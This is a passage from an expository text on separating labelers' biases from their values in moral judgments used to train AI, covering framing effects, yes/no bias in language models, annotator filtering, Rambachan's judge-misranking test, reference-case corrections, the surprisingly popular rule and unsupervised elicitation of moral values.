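The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the difference in wording is irrelevant. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. On that reading, the certain option is better under the first wording than under the second, so both majorities could be choosing sensibly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been equally strong in the second scenario each participant saw. Instead, people's second answers moved toward those typical of the wording they had seen first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledge that the effects may be rational on some other interpretation.

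The order of the cases may also be relevant. After judging the push, someone may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills a person who was in no danger. If so, the harsher rating of 4.2 reflects what they learned. But it could also reflect lingering horror at the push, which would make 3.2 the better measure. The ratings fit both explanations. Judgments of the push changed less, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

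### Yes-or-no questions and language models

Language models can be far more sensitive to wording than people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so reversing the question reversed their decision. The people in their two studies (474 and 491 participants) did not show this bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the difference also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. A model that always answered "no" would seem very lenient if asked whether acts were wrong and very harsh if asked whether they were acceptable.

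Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the labels on the options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)." They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments were unreliable.

Reversing a question changes several things at once, so the resulting gap doesn't show what caused it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately in 1.35 million trials with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas. For each pair of reversed questions, let p₊ be how often a model favors a given course of action when "yes" supports it, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" supports it. Huang calculates

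bias = p₊ − p₋ and stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

For the silent host, with condemnation as the course in question, the bias is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and the stance is 0.60 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.05. On a scale from −1 to 1, a stance of 0.05 corresponds to a rate of 52.5%. The formula therefore gives the row of the table where the two biases are equal and opposite.

A test that also reverses the printed order of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, the bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and Huang's figures imply −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum, −0.70, is the pull away from the word "yes," and half the difference, −0.21, is the pull away from the option printed first.

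GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, seemed nearly unbiased on the ordinary reversed-question test, scoring −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their meanings and order, the model showed a pull of 0.42 toward affirming what the question proposed. The ordinary test can't separate this pull from a preference for or against the word "yes", because affirming the proposal and saying "yes" are the same response in a yes-or-no question. If the two pulls are opposite, they could cancel. A model can therefore answer two wordings almost consistently and still have a large bias that a different kind of rewording would expose.

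### Removing inconsistent annotators

If inconsistency is a sign of error, one remedy is to discard the most inconsistent labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of doing this in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, while in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful possible chatbot prompts were.

The typical annotator scored the two items at least 15 points apart in 56% of the similar pairs they rated in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone gave scores that far apart to the same reply from the same model. One person scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

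Ghafouri and colleagues decided that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each reply. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one may produce the same scores.

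For PluriHarms, they compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Three pairs met this description:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

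More than a fifth of annotators gave very different ratings to the two prompts about an app, but the differences canceled out, so the averages were almost equal. The share of inconsistent people is therefore a poor measure of systematic bias. For the reactor prompts, the averages differed by 14.9 points. If the prompts were equally harmful, at least one average was off by 7.45 points or more. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others could reasonably disagree.

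Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency to study filtering. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings varied about as much within a theme as they did overall.

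Annotators with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift in mean ratings that filtering produces. If the halves are equal in size, however, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

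The finding that filtering changes 18.6% of majority harm labels comes from simulations of small datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues drew five annotators at a time and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful." Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some labels are evidently close enough to the threshold to change whichever half is removed. Removing half the annotators at random would show how many labels change by chance.

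None of this shows that the filtered labels are more correct, because the ratio penalizes annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to extreme. Someone who rates them all 90 will look more consistent than someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, though the second person may be judging more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect a graphic story about abusing a cat to get a higher rating than a milder one.

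Filtering out inconsistent labelers can also make a bias worse. Suppose every omission in a set is wrong by the values of all 100 labelers. Forty of them excuse every omission because of omission bias, while the other 60 each have a 70% chance of condemning any given omission on a given day. The recorded rate of condemnation is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%, and the correct rate is 100%. Keeping only the perfectly consistent labelers would probably reduce the recorded rate to zero.

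In PluriHarms, filtering made the labels stricter. Whether stricter labels are better depends on how harmful the prompts really are, which can't be determined from the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the labels.

### Repeated and crossed designs

Researchers can learn more from inconsistency if they plan for it when they collect the verdicts. In a repeated design, the same labeler judges the same case more than once. In a crossed design, every labeler judges every case, or every wording appears in every order. Each comparison holds some sources of variation fixed:

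| Comparison | Possible causes of a difference | What cancels out |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler judges the same case and wording twice | Attention, mood, memory of the first answer | The labeler's values and constant biases |
| Randomly chosen groups see different wordings of a case | The wording | Values, and any bias common to both wordings |
| Two labelers judge the same case and wording | Differences in values, biases or attention | Values and biases they share |

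Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. Comparing the two answers can identify people who answer almost at random.

Chew and colleagues' measurement framework uses such designs to divide labeling errors among items, annotators and occasions. In their study of relations between sentences, they estimated how much the tendency to make errors varied across items and across annotators, as a standard deviation in log-odds. Items varied more than annotators (0.74 versus 0.30) when the consensus label was the standard of correctness, but annotators varied more (1.19 versus 0.05) when the standard was each annotator's own later review.

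Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error by the consensus standard, but only about two-thirds the odds by the annotators' own standard. Annotators departed from the consensus on these items and still endorsed their answers two months later. The consensus figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. The contrast still matters for moral verdicts, because where errors appear depends on the standard researchers choose, even when a good design separates the sources of inconsistency.

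Chew and colleagues also warn that sparse data can make these sources hard to separate. If each labeler sees only a few cases, and none twice, a strict labeler may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one who happened to see worse acts.

### Auditing the labeler's state of mind

The circumstances in which someone gives a verdict can also affect it systematically. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions may change what paid raters prefer. Some data workers spend long shifts reading about violence and abuse, with little support. Under strain, they might come to favor chatbot replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

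If strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting reply, the overall rate of comforting choices rises by 3 points (0.20 × 15). More ratings wouldn't reduce this shift, even if the raters were statistically independent. Correlated answers would also shrink the effective number of raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

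These numbers are hypothetical, and the authors have no direct evidence that the effect exists. Their most direct prediction is that the more disturbing material raters have seen, the more they prefer validating replies. Testing this would require companies' records of who rated what and when. Changes in the tasks that raters receive could also cause a rise, so establishing the cause would take an experiment or a design that separates the two explanations.

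Outside researchers can test only for traces of raters' stress in AI models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, from successive stages of its training. The pilot would check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable and whether the pattern of comforting language is strongest on prompts about distress. It would not show that raters' stress caused the pattern, because the versions also differ in their training data and methods.

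A similar audit of moral verdicts could assign cases at random to the beginning or end of a shift. If labelers condemned the silent host 10 points less often at the end, and their values had not changed, then their bias must have changed by 10 points. Deciding which verdicts to trust would again require a normative assumption. Most people would trust the rested labelers more, but someone who has read fifty stories about harm may also have learned to recognize excuses or notice details she missed at first.

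### Errors that never vary

An annotator who misreads a term the same way every time will pass any test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative." Her ratings may be sincere and highly repeatable, but they measure something other than what the researchers intended. Similarly, a labeler who takes "wrong" to mean "illegal" might excuse the silent host every time she reads about him.

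Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the question and checking whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Comparing groups can expose a misreading only if at least one group doesn't share it.

Stable biases are hard to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a model on ratings held back from training won't reveal a bias if the same strained workforce supplied those ratings. Huang found that models' moral stances were fairly stable across many rating scales and wordings. Huang takes this as evidence of a consistent disposition and does not judge whether the stances are morally right.

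Suppose omission bias makes Dana excuse the silent host whatever the wording, order or occasion. Then b(x, f) is the same for every f, and every difference the learner can measure is zero. Her verdicts match those of someone whose values really do excuse him.

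## What outside information would identify a bias, and what it assumes

To tell Dana apart from someone whose values really excuse the silent host, a learner needs information besides their verdicts. It could use what happened after a decision, cases whose answers it already knows, or labelers' guesses about how other people will answer. It could also ask people to judge again under better conditions, or look for moral knowledge inside a language model. Each of these can reveal some errors, but only under an assumption that the verdicts can't test.

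### Outcomes and an exclusion restriction

Some judgments depend on a prediction, and later events can show whether the prediction was right. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used court records to test whether judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in these predictions.

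A judge who jails many low-risk defendants may overestimate their risk, or may estimate it correctly and care little about the harm of jailing people. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that is not in the records. And nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have come to court if they had been released.

Rambachan assumes that a judge minds two mistakes: releasing someone who will miss court and jailing someone who would have appeared. The judge should release anyone whose risk of missing court is below a threshold, which depends on how much the judge minds each mistake. For example, if the judge thinks the first mistake is three times as bad as the second, the threshold is 25%.

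Without further restrictions, any pattern of release decisions is consistent with the judge having accurate beliefs. If every recorded characteristic of a defendant can affect the judge's values, the judge could have a separate risk threshold for each type of defendant. Some set of thresholds will match the decisions, provided that within each type the people in jail could be at least as risky as those released. If the people in jail could have had any level of risk, perhaps all of them would have missed court and the judge knew it. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, except that the values have a simple form and the beliefs have to be accurate.

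The test therefore needs two restrictions. One, called an exclusion restriction, is that certain features affect a judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's values. Suppose race and age may affect a judge's values, but a record of missed court dates may not. All defendants of the same race and age then face the same threshold, so any difference in how the judge treats them must come from beliefs about their risk.

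The other restriction is a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been. Courts in New York assign judges to cases almost at random within a courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of the defendants with short records of missed court dates, and 18% of the whole group go free and miss court. Even if the other 10% would all have missed court too, the total would be at most 28% of the group. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of the same kind of defendant, and 10% of the group go free and miss court. Because the 28% limit applies to this group too, at most another 18% of the group would have missed court if everyone had been released. This judge jailed 40% of the group, so at most 45% of those jailed would have missed court.

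Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who have long records of missed court dates, and half of them miss court. The average risk of the people a judge releases can't be above the judge's threshold, and the average risk of those the judge jails can't be below it, so this judge's threshold would have to be at least 50% and at most 45%, which is impossible. If the exclusion restriction holds, no combination of values, private information and accurate beliefs can explain these decisions. Rambachan calls this a misranking and proves that decisions fit accurate beliefs exactly when there are no misrankings.

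The 2022 version of Rambachan's paper describes the data in detail. It covers arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. There were too many combinations of characteristics to compare directly, so Rambachan trained a statistical model on defendants whom other judges had released, then used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The test gave these results under four different exclusion restrictions:

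| Characteristics that may affect a judge's values | Judges with misrankings |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

These figures allow for the false alarms that testing 25 judges can produce. Without that correction, they range from 48% to 56%. Rambachan's conclusion that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes is therefore a cautious lower bound. It means at least 5 of the 25 busiest judges and does not cover all 265 in the sample.

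Where the data revealed the direction of the mistake, the judges underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Every judge's largest misranking involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and for most of these judges it involved Black defendants. Rambachan calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes, letting an algorithm make only the decisions about defendants in these two groups would do at least as well as the judges, but letting it make every decision could do worse.

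A misranking could also mean that the exclusion restriction is false. For example, some judges may think it is worse to jail people with steady jobs, and those people may differ from other defendants in their records of missed court dates. Rambachan lists three ways to defend a restriction. Researchers can follow earlier work, appeal to legal or social norms about what ought not to count, or try several restrictions and see whether the conclusion changes. Appealing to norms makes the restriction a normative assumption, because it concerns what judges should value rather than what they do value.

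This method can find factual errors behind a verdict but not errors of value. Court records show who missed court, but not how bad it is to jail someone needlessly. The method would therefore not flag a judge who ranks defendants correctly by risk but would jail anyone with a 1% risk of missing court.

The same approach could work for some moral verdicts. If labelers condemn a doctor for not mentioning a side effect because they think it is common, medical records showing that it is extremely rare would reveal their mistake. But labelers have nothing to predict in the case of the silent host, because the story states that a warning would have stopped the guest from drinking the juice. A learner could adopt an exclusion restriction under which the difference between acting and staying silent affects only labelers' beliefs, but this assumes that labelers don't value the difference, which is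 the point in dispute.

### Reference cases

In a reference case, the learner takes the correct verdict as known from some other source. If it has enough of these, it can estimate how often labelers err by counting their mistakes. Suppose labelers are wrong about half the time on some kind of case. The standard error of an estimate from *n* reference cases is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 400 cases, the standard error of an estimated error rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points in each direction. Halving that margin would take 1,600 cases. The margin is smaller for error rates further from 50%, and for a rate of 10% it is about 3 points with 400 cases.

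All 400 cases have to be of the kind in question. If only 20 of them are omissions, the margin of error for omissions is about 22 points. The estimate helps with new cases only if the bias carries over to them. Omission bias, for example, seems stronger for injury than for littering.

If the bias does carry over, the learner can correct for it. Suppose that, on reference cases, labelers condemn 50% of wrongful omissions and 10% of harmless ones. In a large new set of omissions, they condemn 40%. If *s* is the share of the new omissions that are wrongful, then

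0.50s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.40,

so *s* is 75%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates when AI models do the labeling, and allows the rates to differ between kinds of output.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need a model of the bias. The learner averages all the labelers' verdicts, then adds the average difference between the correct verdicts and the labelers' verdicts on the reference cases. For example, labelers might condemn 40% of 100,000 omissions. If the correct condemnation rate on a random 400 of these is 35 percentage points higher than the labelers' rate on the same 400, the corrected rate for the whole set is 75%. This works for any bias, as long as the reference cases are a random sample of the whole set.

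The other 99,600 verdicts add surprisingly little. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many trusted labels a large supply of biased ones can replace. If ρ is the correlation between the biased labels and the correct ones, an unlimited supply of biased labels makes each trusted label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

trusted labels. They prove that no unbiased method can do better without modeling the individual cases. In the omission example, ρ² is 0.125, so 400 reference cases with unlimited biased verdicts are worth about as much as 457 reference cases alone. The margin of error shrinks from 4.2 points to 4.0.

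Dorner and colleagues mainly studied how to test AI models. Their central theorem is that if the labelers are right no more often than the model they are evaluating, ρ² is at most one half, so biased labels can at best double the value of the trusted ones. They tested this on exam questions and comparisons of chatbot replies, using AI models as the labelers. With yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models evaluated a much weaker one. The theorem also applies to human labelers. A moral model that had learned to correct people's biases would be more accurate than those people, so their verdicts would be of limited use in testing it.

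Scoring such a model against people's verdicts could even penalize it for being right. Suppose verdicts are yes or no, and labelers get 80% of cases right. Models A and B both get all of those cases right, plus another 5% for Model A and another 15% for Model B. Because a model agrees with the labelers when both are wrong, Model A agrees with them on 95% of cases and Model B on only 85%, although Model B is right more often. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every model being compared is right on all the cases the labelers get right.

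Labelers who give the correct answer 85% of the time can still have a large bias. If all their mistakes go the same way, they condemn 15 percentage points too many cases, or 15 too few.

These results assume trusted labels, but someone has to certify a moral reference case. Shah and colleagues could give their learner some of the true rewards because they had chosen the simulated people's goals. Nobody has chosen the moral truth, and anyone who claims independent access to it faces Cummins's dilemma. If an error is a verdict the labeler would withdraw on reflection, the labeler can certify the case, but only after reflecting on it. Engineers could also rely on an ethics committee or a legal text, but they would then have to decide whose judgment should count.

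Any bias in the certified verdicts passes directly into the correction. If the certifiers in the example above excused a third of the wrongful omissions and made no other mistakes, the corrected rate would settle at 50% instead of 75%, however many reference cases the learner had. Certifiers may also prefer clear cases because they are easier to agree on. The reference cases would then not be a random sample, so the guarantee behind prediction-powered inference would not apply.

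### Predictions of other people's answers

Labelers can also predict how other people will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. If 40% of labelers say that the silent host did something wrong, but labelers on average predicted that only 25% would say so, the rule selects "wrong," even though most labelers said "not wrong."

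The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The people who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. As a result, "yes" gets fewer votes than the group predicted, and the rule correctly selects "no."

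Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence levels can never determine the correct answer by themselves, even with unlimited respondents who reason perfectly. They illustrate this with a simple model of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
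|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so the two questions cannot be told apart until people predict one another's answers. In this model, people know how the votes would split if each answer were correct, but not which answer is correct. For Philadelphia, 67% would say yes if the correct answer were no, and 95% if it were yes. Since nobody is certain, every prediction falls between these two figures, and the actual vote of 67% is at the bottom of the range. For Columbia, the figures are 17% and 67%, so the same vote is at the top.

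The same reasoning applies to any question with two answers. If people reason this way and not everyone votes for the correct answer, the group will on average underestimate how many people vote for it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would be split fairly evenly.

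The art prices are the closest of these to a shared bias. Most people assumed that an unfamiliar piece was probably cheap, because most art is. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected this by classifying a piece as expensive if it got about 25% of the votes, instead of a majority.

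The rule needs an informed minority because the votes have to depend on the correct answer. Suppose a nurse withholds a drug, and a few labelers know that no other treatment exists. They will condemn the nurse and expect most others not to, so the rule could pick up what they know. But suppose 40% of labelers would condemn the silent host whether or not he did wrong. People who know this will predict 40%, so the votes will match their predictions and give no evidence about whether he did wrong.

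A surprise can also arise because people misjudge one another. The average prediction could be 25% if those who condemn the host correctly expect 40% to agree with them, while those who excuse him expect only 15% to condemn him. The rule would then select "wrong" because the majority overestimated how many people share its view, which might happen if people who condemn silence rarely say so.

Like the Dawid-Skene model, the rule assumes that one answer is correct for everybody. If people's considered values differ, a surprisingly large minority doesn't show that anyone is mistaken. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for questions whose answers nobody can verify, including legal disputes and artistic merit, but they tested it only on questions with known answers.

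### Judging again under better conditions

A more direct way to test a verdict is to remove a possible cause of error and ask again. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes this for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. It describes a surgeon who had to choose a patient at 3 a.m., with only minutes to decide and no time to read the charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to train an AI system on the surgeon's choices in hundreds of cases, then have it predict what the surgeon would choose without ignorance, confusion or partiality.

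First, they ask people which features of patients should and should not affect the decision. They then present pairs of patients in which those features conflict, and use machine learning to model how each person weighs them. To find out how people would judge under better conditions, they suggest three kinds of experiment:

1. To measure the effect of ignorance, give people different amounts of information about the patients. If someone's choice changes, and they agree that the new information is relevant, their first choice depended on not having it.
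2. To look for confusion, describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused them.
3. To reduce partiality, hide features that people agree should not count, such as race and religion. Some bias can still enter through related features such as postal codes, so researchers should also check whether otherwise similar Black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney.

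This approach is attractive partly because it uses people's own standards. In early surveys, the vast majority of participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. If their choices still depended on race, they would be making a mistake by their own standards. Each feature they rule out serves as a normative restriction on values, like the legal and social norms that Rambachan mentions. But participants disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record or number of dependents should matter, so their standards don't determine whether using those features is a bias.

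Researchers could ask the same question about omissions. Suppose most labelers say it should make no difference whether a host hands over the harmful juice or silently lets his guest drink it. If their verdicts on the two hosts still differ by 30 percentage points, they have reason to think at least one of the verdicts is wrong. They could respond by condemning the silent host more often, condemning the active host less often, or deciding that the difference matters after all. Someone like Dana might say from the start that it matters, and the test would find no error.

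Giving labelers more information can separate ignorance from other explanations for their verdicts. Suppose researchers tell a random half of the labelers how ill the guest will become, and 55% of that half condemn the silent host, compared with 40% of the others. If the information is accurate and relevant, and would not change verdicts on the active host, then ignorance accounts for 15 points of the 30-point gap in condemnation between the two hosts. The other 15 points could still reflect either bias or values.

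Adding information usually gives a reason to prefer one set of verdicts, whereas randomly varying the wording of a question does not. But that reason is weaker when researchers choose which facts to provide. A vivid description of the guest's suffering might inform people, or it might make them judge more emotionally. Even the complexity test is ambiguous, because a feature may really matter more in combination with others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion may be hard to distinguish from this context-dependence.

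There is some evidence that information changes moral views. Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they say confirmed his claim. The study supports the idea that researchers can estimate informed opinion, but it doesn't test the AI system that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose. They say they have not run all of the experiments they suggest.

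Kidney decisions may be a difficult first case to study. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that earlier studies found widespread disagreement and hesitation about them, even in controlled experiments. If people's choices keep changing, a single change after they receive new information is weak evidence that the information caused it. Researchers would need a comparison group that judges again without the new information.

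### A language model's own coherence

Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of moral argument. If they have picked up a concept of right and wrong from it, a learner might be able to extract that concept without relying on labelers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots.

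Internal Coherence Maximization is an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It starts by labeling a few cases at random, then repeatedly labels another case or changes an existing label. It scores the whole set by how well the language model can predict each label from the others, with a penalty for contradictions such as rating A above B and B above A. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

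Alizadeh and colleagues applied the algorithm to four open models. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, the collection of moral judgments behind Delphi, its labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. The algorithm did as well as or better than models the researchers had trained on human labels. On the everyday moral scenarios in ETHICS, agreement for the model Mistral 7B rose from 67% with ordinary prompting to 96%. The algorithm did worse on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant, where Mistral 7B reached 60%.

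All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, so they can't show that the algorithm corrects human errors. If people are wrong about 10% of cases, an algorithm that is always right will score 90%, while one that copies every human mistake will score 100%. If people are right about 90% of cases and an algorithm agrees with them on 81%, its accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 91%. It would be more accurate than people only if it disagreed with them on nearly every case they got wrong.

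High agreement suggests that the models already contain much of what people would say, which could make labeling cheaper but is also a reason to expect the models to share people's biases. A rule that excuses every omission is consistent and easy to predict, so the algorithm has no basis for rejecting it. The models' training text may also have included some of the human labels, since both datasets are older than the models. The two datasets are not fully independent either, because Norm Bank includes examples from ETHICS.

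Alizadeh and colleagues also used a test whose answers didn't come from labelers. It combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, for example, that women should have the right to equal pay. The algorithm's labels did not affirm the right in 4.1% of cases, compared with 11.97% for the original models and 9.85% for their chatbot versions.

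Here the declaration supplies the reference verdicts, so the test can detect a bias that labelers share. However, a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. An algorithm that looks for predictable labels might move toward that answer without understanding rights any better. A stronger test would include claims that contradict the declaration.

### Comparing the sources

| Source | What it can identify | What it assumes | How it fails |
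|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with an exclusion restriction | Mistaken predictions behind a verdict | Certain features affect beliefs but not values | People do value those features, or the case involves no prediction |
| Reference cases | The size and direction of a bias on one kind of case | The reference verdicts are correct, and the bias carries over to new cases | Certifiers share the bias or choose unusually clear cases |
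| Predictions of others' answers | A majority's mistake that a minority can see | One answer is correct for everyone, and votes depend on it | Nobody is better informed, or people misjudge what others think |
| Judging again under better conditions | Verdicts that people would withdraw by their own standards | The new conditions improve judgment | The bias survives, or the new information sways people without informing them |
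| A language model's coherence | Moral patterns that the model has already learned | The most coherent pattern is the correct one | The model has learned people's biases |

A learner can combine these sources. The coherence algorithm could label a large set of omissions with little human effort, and people could carefully reconsider a random sample of 400, with full information and matching acts for comparison. The learner could then use the reconsidered verdicts as reference cases to estimate how far the original labelers and the algorithm each depart from them. The sample should include cases on which the labelers and the algorithm agree, because reviewing only their disagreements would miss any mistake they share. If Dana still excuses the silent host after reconsidering, her verdict becomes the reference, and the learner will record no error.
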